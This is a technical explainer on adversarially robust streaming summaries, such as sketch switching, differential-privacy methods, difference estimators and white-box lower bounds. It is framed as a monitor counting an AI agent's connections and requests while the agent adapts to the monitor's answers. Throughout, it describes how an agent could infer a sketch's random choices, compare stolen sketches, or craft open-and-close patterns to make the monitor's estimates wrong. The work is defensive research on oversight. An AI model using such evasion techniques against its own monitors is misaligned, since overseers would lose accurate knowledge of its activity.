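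The risk is greater when an agent steals several sketches that use the same key. Someone who knows that a certain host is in all of them can compare their registers to work out part of that host's hash value. According to Desfontaines's thesis, HLL++ makes this easier because it stores full hash values while the count is small. An agent knows exactly which hosts it contacted and when, so it is well placed to make these comparisons. Desfontaines, Lochbihler and Basin conclude in *Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (2018) that operators should consider such sketches as sensitive as the raw data.

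Landau Feibish and colleagues describe TrustSketch, which runs sketches inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields programs from other software on the same machine. Alternatively, homomorphic encryption would let a monitor update and merge sketches while they remain encrypted, but according to Desfontaines's thesis, it is too resource-intensive for most uses.

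### When the attacker sees everything

A secret key does not protect against a white-box adversary, because the adversary can read it. Ajtai and colleagues proved that no small summary can accurately estimate $F_2$ or the norm against a white-box adversary with unlimited computing power.

The proof treats the sketch's memory as a message between two people. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of 500 hosts out of a possible 1,000. Either the lists are identical, or each contains at least 50 hosts that the other doesn't. Alice inserts her hosts into a sketch and sends its memory to Bob, who inserts his. If the lists are identical, 500 hosts occur twice and $F_2$ is 2,000. Otherwise, at most 450 hosts occur twice and at least 100 occur once, so $F_2$ is at most 1,900. Bob can therefore tell which case applies from an estimate of $F_2$ that is within 2%.

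A very short message is enough for this task if Alice and Bob can make random choices. But a white-box sketch has to work even if Bob chooses his list after reading the memory, so at least one outcome of Alice's random choices must work for every list Bob could have. Alice can search for that outcome and send the resulting memory. Bob can then try every possible outcome of the sketch's remaining random choices and take the majority answer. This procedure uses no randomness, and earlier theorems show that the message must then grow in proportion to the number of possible hosts. Because the message is the sketch's memory, the memory must grow at the same rate.

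The same bound applies to the distinct count. Ajtai and colleagues proved it for estimates within some fixed factor. Woodruff and Zhou report that a 2026 proof extends it to every constant factor, so even an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten would require memory proportional to the number of possible items.

If the algorithm can hide $k$ random bits, this lower bound on memory falls to the order of $n/2^k$. For a billion possible hosts, 30 hidden bits make the bound trivial, so it doesn't conflict with the proofs for 128-bit keys.

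### Using a problem that is hard to solve

More is possible if the attacker has limited computing power. Ajtai and colleagues use the short integer solution problem from cryptography. Given a public matrix $A$ of random whole numbers and a number $q$, the task is to find a nonzero vector $z$ of small whole numbers for which every entry of $Az$ is a multiple of $q$.

This is easy if the matrix has only one row. If the row is $(3, 5, 8)$, then $z = (1, 1, -1)$ works for any $q$, because $3 + 5 - 8 = 0$. For suitable matrices with hundreds of rows, solutions exist but nobody knows a practical way to find one. Like any small linear sketch, one that uses such a matrix maps some nonzero inputs to all zeros, but an attacker can't find those inputs in practice, even after reading the whole matrix.

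*Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) uses this to recover sparse vectors, which have few nonzero entries. Suppose a monitor wants an exact list of an agent's open connections whenever the agent has connections to at most 1,000 hosts. Let $x$ be the vector of open connections per host. The monitor does the following:

1. Keep two linear sketches of $x$. The first is a deterministic one from which the monitor can reconstruct any vector with at most 1,000 nonzero entries. The second is $Ax$, with arithmetic modulo $q$.
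2. When it needs the list, use the first sketch to compute a candidate $y$.
3. Calculate $Ay$ and compare it with $Ax$. If they match and $y$ has at most 1,000 nonzero entries, all within the allowed size, return $y$. Otherwise, report that the agent has connections to more than 1,000 hosts.

The check is necessary because the first sketch can produce a wrong candidate when $x$ has too many nonzero entries. If a wrong candidate $y$ passed the check, $x - y$ would be a nonzero vector of small numbers with $A(x - y) = 0$ modulo $q$, so the attacker would have solved the hard problem.

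The sketch's memory is roughly proportional to its 1,000-entry limit, ignoring logarithmic factors. An ordinary list of open connections takes about as little memory while it stays short. But if an agent briefly opens a million connections, the list overflows, and the monitor can't tell which connections remain after the agent closes most of them. The sketch works again once no more than 1,000 hosts are left.

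Storing $A$ would take far too much memory, so the program computes each column when it needs it, using a public function such as the standard hash SHA-256. The proof assumes this function is perfectly random. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) removes that assumption. Woodruff and Zhou explain that it uses tools from homomorphic encryption.

Any security guarantee here must assume some limit on the attacker's computing power. A sketch with about $k$ words of memory has at most about $n^k$ possible states, so an attacker who could run for about that many steps could find two different inputs that lead to the same state. The attacker could then insert the items of one input and delete the items of the other, and the monitor couldn't detect whether anything was left. With a million possible hosts and $k = 1{,}000$, this would take around $10^{6000}$ steps.

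Because the matrix is public, a fleet of monitors can share it, merge their sketches by addition, and never change a key. But the results are much less precise for large inputs. The sketch above gives an exact distinct count up to 1,000, and beyond that shows only that the count is above 1,000. This is enough for a monitor that raises an alarm when the count passes 1,000.

Norm estimates are worse. Woodruff and Zhou give an error factor of $M\sqrt{n/r}$ for a sketch with $r$ rows that tracks $n$ items, each with a frequency of at most $M$. With a million hosts, 10,000 rows and frequencies up to 10, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

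### Summaries that need no secret

Deterministic summaries such as Misra–Gries make no random choices, so their guarantees hold even against a white-box adversary. An attacker who reads the memory learns nothing it couldn't have calculated from the stream.

Ajtai and colleagues found a randomised algorithm for heavy hitters that also withstands white-box adversaries and needs less memory than Misra–Gries on very long streams. The saving would rarely matter to a monitor. An exact count of up to a trillion events takes only 40 bits, so the counts for 1,000 items fit in 5 kilobytes.

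Item names can take up far more space, for example if they are request texts. Ajtai and colleagues shorten names with a collision-resistant hash function, a public function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output in a realistic amount of time. A monitor could run Misra–Gries on the 32-byte SHA-256 hashes of the texts. With 999 counters of 8 bytes each, the summary would take about 40 kilobytes and include the hash of every text that accounts for more than a thousandth of all requests. An agent that read the whole summary would still be unable to find two texts that share a counter.

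## Robust summaries when activity only accumulates

A secret key protects a single distinct count that only grows, but it doesn't stop an agent from working out the signs in an AMS sketch from the sketch's estimates. A monitor can prevent that by changing its answers less often. This reduces accuracy only slightly when activity only accumulates, as with the requests an agent has sent so far, because a growing total needs few updates if it only has to be roughly right. Most of the methods below build on this idea, and their guarantees hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power, as long as it sees only the monitor's answers. Anything the agent can observe counts as an answer, including a delay or a block.

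### How often an answer has to change

In the earlier example with ten mirror sites, each of the agent's 10,000 requests revealed whether the estimate of $F_2$ had risen. Suppose the monitor instead publishes an answer accurate to within about 10%, and responds only when that answer changes. With 10,000 requests, $F_2$ can't exceed 100 million, and a number growing from 1 to 100 million can increase by a factor of 1.1 only 193 times. The agent therefore gets fewer than 200 signals instead of 10,000.

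Ben-Eliezer and colleagues call the largest possible number of such changes the flip number. For a statistic $g$, an accuracy $\varepsilon$ and streams of $m$ events, it is the largest $k$ for which some stream has $k$ moments $t_1 < \dots < t_k$ with

$$g(f^{(t_{j-1})}) \notin (1 \pm \varepsilon)\, g(f^{(t_j)}) \quad \text{for } j = 2, \ldots, k$$

In words, the value at each of these moments differs from the previous one by more than a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon$. If $g$ only grows, from 1 to at most $N$, the flip number $\lambda$ is about

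$$\lambda \approx \frac{\ln N}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\ln N}{\varepsilon}$$

For a distinct count that rises to one billion, tracked within factors of 1.1, this is $20.72/0.0953$, or about 217. The initial change from 0 to 1 brings the total to 218. A count that rises to a trillion adds only about 72 more changes. In a stream of a billion events, $F_2$ can reach $10^{18}$, so its flip number is about 435. Accuracy has a larger effect, since tracking the distinct count to one billion within factors of 1.01 takes about 2,080 changes.

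The flip number is small only because the statistic can't fall. A count of open connections can fall, so an agent could change it at every event by repeatedly opening and closing one connection.

### Sketch switching

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues use the flip number to make an ordinary sketch robust. Their method, called sketch switching, works as follows:

1. Start $\lambda$ independent copies of the sketch, each with its own random choices. Set the published answer to 0 and make the first copy active.
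2. Feed every event to all the copies.
3. Compare the published answer with the active copy's estimate. If they differ by less than a factor of about $1 + \varepsilon/2$, publish the same answer again.
4. Otherwise, publish the active copy's estimate, retire that copy for good and make the next one active.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the published answer is 1,000 and copy 30 is active. While copy 30's estimate rises from 1,000 to 1,049, the agent sees no change in the published answer. When the estimate passes about 1,050, the monitor publishes the new value and switches to copy 31.

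To see why this works, we can treat the agent's strategy as a fixed rule that determines each event from the earlier answers. The answer stays at 0 until the first copy triggers a change, so until then the agent's events match the stream its rule would produce if the answer were 0 forever. We can work out that stream without knowing the first copy's random choices, so the stream is independent of them and the ordinary guarantee applies. The agent can learn something about the first copy from the timing of the change and the new answer, but the monitor never uses that copy again.

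By then the second copy has processed the same events, but its estimates haven't affected anything the agent saw. The events so far are therefore independent of the second copy's random choices, and so is the stream that would follow if the new answer never changed. This means the ordinary guarantee covers the second copy until it triggers a change of its own, and the same reasoning applies to every later copy. If each copy fails with probability at most $\delta/\lambda$, the probability that any copy fails is at most $\delta$.

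The proof requires more than 218 copies for 10% accuracy because the copies themselves have errors. In their 2026 monograph, Woodruff and Zhou require each copy to be accurate to within $\varepsilon/8$ and use the flip number for changes of that size, which gives more than 1,600 copies in this example. The simpler figure of 218 is still useful for comparing methods.

The same argument shows when one ordinary sketch is enough. Suppose an agent can observe only one response, a block when its distinct count passes 1,000. The answer changes once, from "allowed" to "blocked", so the monitor needs one copy of the sketch, provided that copy is accurate at every step of a fixed stream. A monitor with three levels of response needs three copies. Each agent's sketch must have its own random choices, because agents that share a hash function could pool what they learn from being blocked.

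### Reusing the copies

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also show that the monitor can rotate through a smaller set of copies. When it retires a copy, it erases it, draws new random choices and restarts it on the rest of the stream. The restarted copy lacks the earlier part of the stream, but this doesn't matter if the statistic has grown enough by the time the monitor uses that copy again.

With 73 copies and factors of 1.1, the distinct count grows by a factor of about 1,050 between a copy's restart and its next use. If the monitor restarts a copy when the count is 1,000, it next uses that copy when the count is about 1,050,000. The copy has missed at most 1,000 of those items, an error of less than 0.1%.

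The number of copies is now on the order of $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$, however long the stream is. The 73 copies would be enough whether the count rises to a billion or a trillion.

### Computation paths

Another method by Ben-Eliezer and colleagues keeps only one sketch but makes its failure probability extremely small. Because the agent's rule is fixed, each possible history of answers leads to exactly one stream. If the answers change rarely and the monitor rounds them to powers of $1 + \varepsilon$, the number of possible histories is limited. The monitor can therefore choose a sketch so reliable that, with high probability, it is accurate on all the corresponding streams at once, and so on whichever of these "computation paths" the agent follows.

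There are still around $10^{2055}$ possible paths, with 218 changes among a billion events and 218 possible values at each change. To keep the overall failure probability to 1%, the sketch's failure probability on each stream can be at most $10^{-2057}$.

This is feasible because memory typically grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the allowed failure probability. For a sketch to be accurate at every step of one fixed stream of a billion events, that logarithm must be about 25, if we simply add up the chances of failure at each step. Covering all the paths raises it to about 4,760, which makes the sketch roughly 190 times as large. 218 separate copies would need a similar amount of memory.

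The sketch also needs far more randomness than a typical secret key provides. If a sketch with a 128-bit seed fails on a stream for even one seed, its failure probability on that stream is at least $2^{-128}$, or about $10^{-39}$. Reaching $10^{-2057}$ requires more than 6,800 random bits.

The computation paths method is most useful when an operator wants an extremely small failure probability anyway, since robustness then adds little memory. It can also be faster than sketch switching, which must update every copy at every event. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues designed a distinct-count algorithm whose running time per event hardly depends on the failure probability, so it stays fast even when that probability is low enough to cover every path.

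### Difference estimators

Sketch switching seems wasteful because it uses a complete new sketch to measure each small increase. Suppose a monitor needs 1% accuracy and has a good estimate of the distinct count when it is 1,000,000. When the count reaches 1,010,000, the monitor only has to measure the extra 10,000, and a 30% error in that figure changes the total by about 0.3%.

*Tight Bounds for Adversarially Robust Streams and Sliding Windows via Difference Estimators* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2020) turns this observation into a method that needs much less memory at high accuracy. Let $u$ be the frequency vector at an earlier time and $v$ the activity since then. A difference estimator approximates the increase $F(u+v) - F(u)$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon F(u)$, if the increase is at most $\gamma F(u)$. For $F_0$ and $F_2$, its memory grows with $\gamma/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$,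 so estimating smaller increases takes less memory.

For $F_2$, the reason comes from expanding the square:

$$F_2(u+v) - F_2(u) = 2\langle u, v\rangle + F_2(v)$$

The term $\langle u, v\rangle$ is the sum over all items of the item's frequency in $u$ times its frequency in $v$. The monitor keeps separate AMS counters for $u$ and $v$, with the same signs. Multiplying each counter for $u$ by the matching counter for $v$ gives $\langle u, v\rangle$ on average, and averaging $d$ such products leaves an error of about $\lVert u\rVert_2 \lVert v\rVert_2/\sqrt{d}$. If the increase is at most $\gamma F_2(u)$, then $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert u\rVert_2$, so the error is at most about $\sqrt{\gamma/d}\,F_2(u)$. Setting $d = \gamma/\varepsilon^2$ reduces this to $\varepsilon F_2(u)$. Ignoring constants, measuring a 1% increase to within 1% of the total takes 100 counters, compared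 with 10,000 for measuring the total to the same accuracy.

For distinct counts, the estimator uses a random sample of the possible items. Suppose 1,000 of the sampled items have already occurred, and the count then rises by 10%. About 100 more sampled items should appear, give or take 10. That error is 10% of the increase, or 1% of the total.

The monitor can't use one difference estimator for a long increase, because it would have to reveal that estimator's value several times along the way. Woodruff and Zhou therefore divide the increase into blocks and combine them like binary digits. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1/8 and a full sketch has just measured $F$. Until $F$ doubles, the answer has to change each time the statistic rises by another eighth of the starting value:

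| Increase so far | Blocks the monitor adds to the starting value |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 |
| 2/8 | 1–2 |
| 3/8 | 1–2, 3 |
| 4/8 | 1–4 |
| 5/8 | 1–4, 5 |
| 6/8 | 1–4, 5–6 |
| 7/8 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 |
| 8/8 | None, because a new full sketch takes over |

Each entry such as "1–4" is one difference estimator. Its value first affects an answer when its block ends, and the monitor then freezes that value. The agent may learn about the estimator's random choices from the answer, but it can no longer change the events in the block, so the frozen value remains correct.

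If a full sketch takes 64 units of memory, estimators for one, two and four eighths take 8, 16 and 32 units. The monitor needs four of the smallest, two of the middle size and one of the largest, so each size takes 32 units in total. With the full sketch, the total is 160 units, while sketch switching would need eight full sketches, or 512 units. The gap widens at higher accuracy because sketch switching needs $1/\varepsilon$ full sketches for each doubling, while the binary scheme adds only one more estimator size each time $\varepsilon$ halves.

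The same division into blocks gives a robust way to find heavy hitters. An item that makes up a large share of the whole stream must make up a large share of at least one block, so the monitor runs an ordinary heavy-hitter algorithm on each block and combines the lists.

The following table gives the memory in bits for $n$ possible items, ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors. Shannon entropy measures how evenly the activity is spread over the items.

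| Statistic | Ordinary sketch | Sketch switching | Difference estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct count | $1/\varepsilon^2 + \log n$ | $1/\varepsilon^3 + (\log n)/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon^2 + (\log n)/\varepsilon$ |
| $F_2$ | $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(\log n)/\varepsilon^3$ | $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Entropy | $(\log^3 n)/\varepsilon^2$ | $(\log^6 n)/\varepsilon^5$ | $(\log^3 n)/\varepsilon^2$ |

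Woodruff and Zhou list the same bounds for $F_2$ and for heavy hitters measured against $\sqrt{F_2}$. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) notes that the robust bound for $F_2$ nearly matches the least memory any ordinary algorithm could use.

But at moderate accuracy, the factors missing from the table can cancel the saving. The blocks' errors add up, so each block's estimator has to be more accurate than in the calculation above. In their monograph, Woodruff and Zhou give a bound for $F_2$ with a factor of $\log^4(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for sketch switching. At 1% error, using natural logarithms, the extra $\log^3(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 98, while the method saves a factor of $1/\varepsilon = 100$. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so a real program might do better, but the formulas alone show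 a memory saving only if the monitor needs an error well below 1%.

Similar guarantees exist when several servers record activity and report to a central one. *$L_p$ Sampling in Distributed Data Streams with Applications to Adversarial Robustness* (2025) gives the first nontrivial robust protocols in this setting for distinct counts and for heavy hitters measured against $\sqrt{F_2}$. For the distinct count, $k$ servers send a total of $k/\varepsilon^2$ bits, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the minimum even without an adversary.

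### Protecting the random choices with differential privacy

Sketch switching retires each copy of the sketch after it has influenced one change in the reported answer. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* that a monitor can keep using the same copies if no answer depends much on any one of them.

Differential privacy normally protects people whose data is in a database. Hassidim and colleagues instead treat the copies' random choices as the database, with one entry per copy. Changing one copy's random choices must have little effect on the probability of any sequence of answers. The scheme does not keep the agent's events private, and there is no reason to hide them from the agent, which produced them.

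The algorithm runs $k$ copies, each accurate with probability at least 9/10 on any fixed stream:

1. Feed each event to all $k$ copies.
2. Count how many copies disagree with the published answer by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Add random noise to this count and compare it with a noisy threshold near $k/2$.
3. If the noisy count is below the threshold, publish the same answer again.
4. Otherwise, publish a private median of the $k$ estimates and draw new noise for the threshold.

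A private median is a value picked at random from near the middle of the ranked estimates, so that changing one estimate hardly affects the probability of any result. The noise in step 2 works similarly, because changing one copy alters the count by at most 1 and the noise is large enough to hide that change.

The proof uses a theorem from statistics about overfitting. An analyst who tests enough hypotheses on one sample will eventually find a pattern that exists only in that sample. Here the sample is the set of $k$ random draws, and the adversary looks for a stream on which most of these copies fail, although a newly drawn copy would probably succeed. By the theorem, an analyst who sees the sample only through differentially private answers is unlikely to overfit. A new copy would be accurate with probability at least 9/10, so with enough privacy at least four fifths of the existing copies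 are accurate at every step. A value near the middle of the ranking must then be accurate too.

### Why the square root of the flip number is enough

Each time the answer changes, the agent learns a little about the copies. These leaks partly cancel, as heads and tails do in a series of coin tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the difference between the number of heads and tails is typically around 100. Similarly, if each change leaks an amount $\eta$, the total leak after $\lambda$ changes is only about $\eta\sqrt{\lambda}$.

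To keep the total below a fixed limit, $\eta$ must be on the order of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. A leak of $\eta$ requires noise of about $1/\eta$, or $\sqrt{\lambda}$ copies. There must be at least that many copies, or the noise would overwhelm their votes. With 218 changes, $\sqrt{\lambda}$ is about 15.

The threshold test protects the copies over any number of events that leave the answer unchanged, and the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

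If $k$ has to be about $\sqrt{\lambda}$, then $k$ copies can support about $k^2$ changes. With 100 copies, that is about 10,000 changes, compared with 100 under sketch switching. Unrelated queries, such as the sizes of different sets, may each need a new answer, so $k$ copies can answer about $k^2$ adaptive queries. The attacks described earlier need roughly that many.

The figure of 15 leaves out logarithmic factors and constants, which are very large. If we take the constants in Hassidim and colleagues' proof literally, the example with 218 changes needs more than 20 million copies. Judged by the formulas, sketch switching is also better for growing statistics. For $F_2$, the private method uses on the order of $(\log^4 n)/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ bits, compared with $(\log n)/\varepsilon^3$ for sketch switching. With a billion possible items and 1% accuracy, the accuracy term makes the private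 method's memory use 10 times smaller, but the logarithms make it about 27,000 times larger. The private method becomes attractive only when the flip number is far larger, as it can be in streams with deletions.

Those streams are also the main target of *A Framework for Adversarial Streaming via Differential Privacy and Difference Estimators* (Attias, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), which combines the two approaches. Ignoring logarithmic factors, difference estimators alone take about $\varepsilon\lambda$ times the memory of one full sketch (22 times in the example), while the combined method takes about $\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$ times (5 in the example). It saves memory by reusing each difference estimator for successive blocks, and it uses differential privacy to protect the estimator's random choices.

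### Samples that need no extra copies

Reservoir sampling can be robust without any of these methods because it draws new randomness after each event. *Adversarial Robustness of Streaming Algorithms through Importance Sampling*, by Braverman, Hassidim and colleagues, extends this to samplers that favour unusual events. For example, a monitor might describe each agent session by a list of numbers and group similar sessions into clusters. A session far from all the earlier ones should have a higher chance of entering the sample. The agent can influence that chance through its behaviour, but not the random draw that follows.

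Braverman and colleagues also proved that a standard technique called merge and reduce is robust. The program collects events into blocks and replaces each block with a small weighted sample that preserves the costs of all possible clusterings. It then combines these samples in pairs and shrinks the results again. The program makes its random choices for a block only after the events in it are fixed, so the agent can't tailor those events to the choices. These results cover clustering, regression and graph compression, but not sketches such as AMS.

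### Problems where robustness provably costs more

For some problems, a robust algorithm needs far more memory than an ordinary one even if nothing is deleted. Woodruff and Zhou report that Kaplan and colleagues proved this in 2021 for a specially constructed problem. An ordinary algorithm can solve it with memory that grows as a power of the logarithm of the input size, but any robust algorithm needs memory that grows as a power of the input size itself. The construction comes from adaptive data analysis, in which someone chooses each new question about a dataset based on earlier answers.

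The same proof shows that, in general, robustness can multiply the memory by about $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Difference estimators avoid this limit for $F_2$ because small increases in $F_2$ take little memory to measure, a property that the problem constructed in the proof lacks. The limit had seemed to imply that a robust estimate of $F_2$ would need $1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ memory, since the flip number of a growing statistic is at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$.

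Graph colouring is a more natural example, and Woodruff and Zhou's monograph includes a proof of the gap. The stream lists the connections in a network, and the algorithm has to give each node a colour so that no two connected nodes share one. An operator could use such a colouring to divide agents into groups whose members have not exchanged messages with each other. But an agent that knows the groups can invalidate the grouping with one message to another member of its own group. The answer may therefore have to change very often even though messages only accumulate, so the algorithm's robustness can no longer rest on a small flip number.

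### The methods compared

The numbers of copies in this table are for a distinct count that rises to a billion and is tracked to within a factor of 1.1. They leave out the constants and logarithmic factors discussed above. The sampling row isn't for a distinct count, because samples of events don't estimate distinct counts well.

| Method | Idea | Copies | Statistics covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch switching | Use a fresh copy after each change of answer | 218, or 73 with reuse | Distinct count, $F_2$, heavy hitters, entropy |
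| Computation paths | Make one sketch reliable on every possible history | 1, about 190 times as large | The same kinds of statistic, including moments above $F_2$ |
| Difference estimators | Measure small increases with small sketches | Memory of about 22 full sketches | Distinct count, $F_2$, heavy hitters, entropy, higher whole-number moments |
| Differential privacy | Hide each copy's influence with noise | About 15 | Any statistic with a limited flip number |
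| Sampling with fresh randomness | Make each random choice after the event | 1 | Percentiles, clustering, regression, graph compression |

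## Robust summaries when activity can be deleted or reset

Many of the counts a monitor needs can fall, because agents close sessions, release memory and finish jobs, and old records expire. To know how many connections an agent has open now, rather than how many it has ever opened, a monitor has to subtract closed connections as well as add new ones.

The methods for growing activity rely on the answer changing only a few hundred times. An agent that repeatedly opens and closes one connection switches the count of open connections between 0 and 1 at every event, so the flip number is as large as the number of events. Over a million events, sketch switching would need a million copies and differential privacy would need about 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. An ordinary health check that connects to a server once a minute produces the same pattern.

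### Exact lists for sparse activity

The agent in this example uses only one host, so the monitor could instead keep an exact count with one entry. Dense-sparse methods extend this idea by storing the items with nonzero frequency exactly while there are few of them. Once there are many, the statistic is large and takes more events to change by a given factor, so the monitor can switch to sketches protected by differential privacy.

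For $F_2$, differential privacy and an exact list take roughly the same memory when $D$, the number of hosts with open connections, is $m^{0.4}$, where $m$ is the number of events in the stream. For a billion events, that is about 4,000 hosts. $F_2$ is at least $D$, and about $\sqrt{D}$ connections to a single host can double it, so the stream may contain around $m/\sqrt{D}$ large changes. Differential privacy then needs about $\sqrt{m/\sqrt{D}}$ copies, and the exact list needs $D$ entries.

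Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal report in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries* that the best known bound for $F_2$ at the time was $m^{0.4}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that a very simple rule can produce a stream with many active items and many changes. An adversary following this rule contacts new hosts until the estimate reaches a threshold. It then opens connections to one other host until the estimate has clearly risen, closes them until it has fallen, and repeats. It only has to remember whether it is opening or closing connections.

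The bound stops being useful once the stream length $m$ reaches $n^{2.5}$, where $n$ is the number of possible items. At that length $m^{0.4}$ equals $n$, so the monitor might as well store every item's frequency.

*Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) gives a robust algorithm for $F_2$ on turnstile streams whose memory grows only with powers of $\log n$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This refuted a long-standing conjecture that every robust algorithm for these streams needs memory proportional to $n$, even to estimate a frequency moment within a constant factor. The conjecture was reasonable because all known small-memory algorithms for long turnstile streams used linear sketches, and attacks had shown that a robust linear sketch needs that much memory.

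### Estimator, corrector and learner

Let $z$ be the frequency vector at some moment in the stream and $q$ the changes since then, so the current vector is $z + q$. The monitor keeps two independent AMS sketches, an old one that processes the whole stream and a new one that processes only $q$. The old sketch could estimate the current $F_2$ directly, but every answer would reveal something about its signs, so the algorithm is designed to use it rarely.

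Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert z+q\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\langle z,q\rangle + \lVert q\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the $F_2$ of $z$. The monitor can estimate $\lVert z\rVert^2$ once from the old sketch and reuse the number, and it can estimate $\lVert q\rVert^2$ from the new sketch. Neither gives it the cross term $2\langle z,q\rangle$. Suppose the agent has three connections open to host A and four to host B, so $\lVert z\rVert^2 = 25$. Here is how well the sum works without the cross term:

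| What the agent does next | $\lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert q\rVert^2$ | True $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Opens five connections to host C | 25 + 25 = 50 | 50 |
| Opens three more to A and three more to B | 25 + 18 = 43 | 85 |
| Closes three to A and three to B | 25 + 18 = 43 | 1 |

The sum is exact when the new activity involves different hosts. It is badly wrong when the new activity overlaps with the old, but in that case $q$ contains information about $z$. The algorithm uses this information by maintaining a guess $v$ at the old vector $z$, which starts at zero. It has three parts:

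- The **estimator** computes $\lVert z-v\rVert^2 + \lVert v+q\rVert^2$, taking the first term from the old sketch and the second from the new one.
- The **corrector** checks this number against the old sketch. If the two are close, the monitor publishes the estimator's number. Otherwise, it publishes the corrector's.
- The **learner** improves the guess after each correction.

The estimator gives the simple sum in the table when $v = 0$ and exactly $\lVert z+q\rVert^2$ when $v = z$. In between, it omits the term $2\langle z-v, v+q\rangle$, so it can be wrong only if $v+q$ overlaps with $z-v$, the part of $z$ that the learner hasn't found yet.

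In the last row of the table, $q$ is $(-3,-3)$, so the learner moves its guess from $(0,0)$ toward $(3,3)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it moves to about $(0.35, 0.35)$, which reduces $\lVert z-v\rVert^2$ from 25 to 20.3. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* that the learner can instead jump to the closest point to $z$ that it can build from the queries that caused corrections. Here that point is $(3.5, 3.5)$. Both terms of the estimator are then 0.5, so they sum to the true value, 1.

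Storing $v$ could take as much memory as storing $z$, so the monitor keeps only sketches of $v$. Because the sketches are linear, the monitor can update them by adding multiples of sketches it already has.

### Why corrections are rare

Suppose the corrector finds a relative error of at least $\varepsilon$. The missing term is then at least $\varepsilon\lVert z+q\rVert^2$ in size, and rearranging gives, up to a constant,

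$$|\langle z-v,\, v+q\rangle| \ge \varepsilon\,\lVert z-v\rVert\,\lVert v+q\rVert$$

The learner changes its guess to $v' = v + \alpha(v+q)$. The step $\alpha$ has the same sign as $\langle z-v, v+q\rangle$ and size $\varepsilon\lVert z-v\rVert / \lVert v+q\rVert$, which the monitor can calculate from the estimates it already has. The new squared distance from $z$ is

$$\lVert z-v'\rVert^2 = \lVert z-v\rVert^2 - 2\alpha\langle z-v, v+q\rangle + \alpha^2\lVert v+q\rVert^2 \le (1-\varepsilon^2)\lVert z-v\rVert^2$$

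The middle term subtracts at least $2\varepsilon^2\lVert z-v\rVert^2$, and the last term adds back $\varepsilon^2\lVert z-v\rVert^2$. Each correction therefore removes at least a fraction $\varepsilon^2$ of the remaining squared distance. In the example above, the correction removed 19%, compared with the guaranteed 1%, because the overlap was strong.

The squared distance starts at $\lVert z\rVert^2$, which is at most some power of $n$, so there can be only about $(\log n)/\varepsilon^2$ corrections. If $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is $10^{18}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, about 4,100 corrections reduce the squared distance to 1. This limit holds however long the stream is and however often the true answer changes. An agent that opens and closes the same connection a billion times changes the answer each time but soon stops causing corrections.

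The old sketch affects what the agent sees only through these corrections and the refreshed estimate of $\lVert z-v\rVert^2$ after each one. The computation paths method can therefore protect the sketch, using memory that grows roughly in proportion to the number of corrections instead of the number of events.

### Fresh sketches at every level

The new sketch still needs protection, since it contributes $\lVert v+q\rVert^2$ to almost every answer. Estimating $\lVert v+q\rVert^2$ is the same problem on a shorter stream, so the algorithm splits $q$ into an earlier and a later part, starts another sketch for the later part, and uses the previous sketch as its corrector. It keeps splitting until each block is a single event. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the stream's length, and only one sketch per level must be active at any time.

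The algorithm avoids the limit on fixed linear sketches because the random choices for later blocks haven't been made while the agent is probing earlier ones, and because each sketch influences only a limited number of answers. Every component is a linear sketch, but the whole algorithm isn't, since two streams with the same final frequencies can leave it in different states.

The errors from the levels add up, so each level must be more accurate than the final answer, which also means more corrections per level. Gribelyuk and colleagues first obtain a memory bound of about $(\log^{11} n)/\varepsilon^6$ bits, then use differential privacy to reduce it to about $(\log^{9.5} n)/\varepsilon^4$. For a billion possible items and 10% accuracy, the smaller bound gives about 4 petabytes, ignoring constant factors, while an exact 8-byte counter for every item would take 8 gigabytes. The result refutes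 the conjecture, which concerns growth as $n$ increases, but a monitor of this size would use less memory with exact counts.

The same algorithm can find heavy hitters measured against $\sqrt{F_2}$. Suppose $F_2$ is 1,000,000 and the monitor must find every host with at least 100 connections, a tenth of $\sqrt{F_2}$. It simulates adding 50 connections to each host in turn and checks how much $F_2$ rises. The rise is $150^2 - 100^2 = 12{,}500$ for a host with 100 connections and $100^2 - 50^2 = 7{,}500$ for one with 50. To distinguish them, the monitor needs an estimate of $F_2$ accurate to a fraction of a percent. The method is also slow when there are many possible hosts, because the monitor has to test each one.

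### Distinct counts and other moments

For distinct counts, the February paper gave estimates only within a constant factor, and its memory still grew as a small power of $n$. In July 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues extended the $1 \pm \varepsilon$ guarantee to every moment from $F_0$ to $F_2$, again with memory that grows only with powers of $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log n$. A monitor can therefore estimate how many hosts an agent is currently connected to, even if the agent reacts to every answer.

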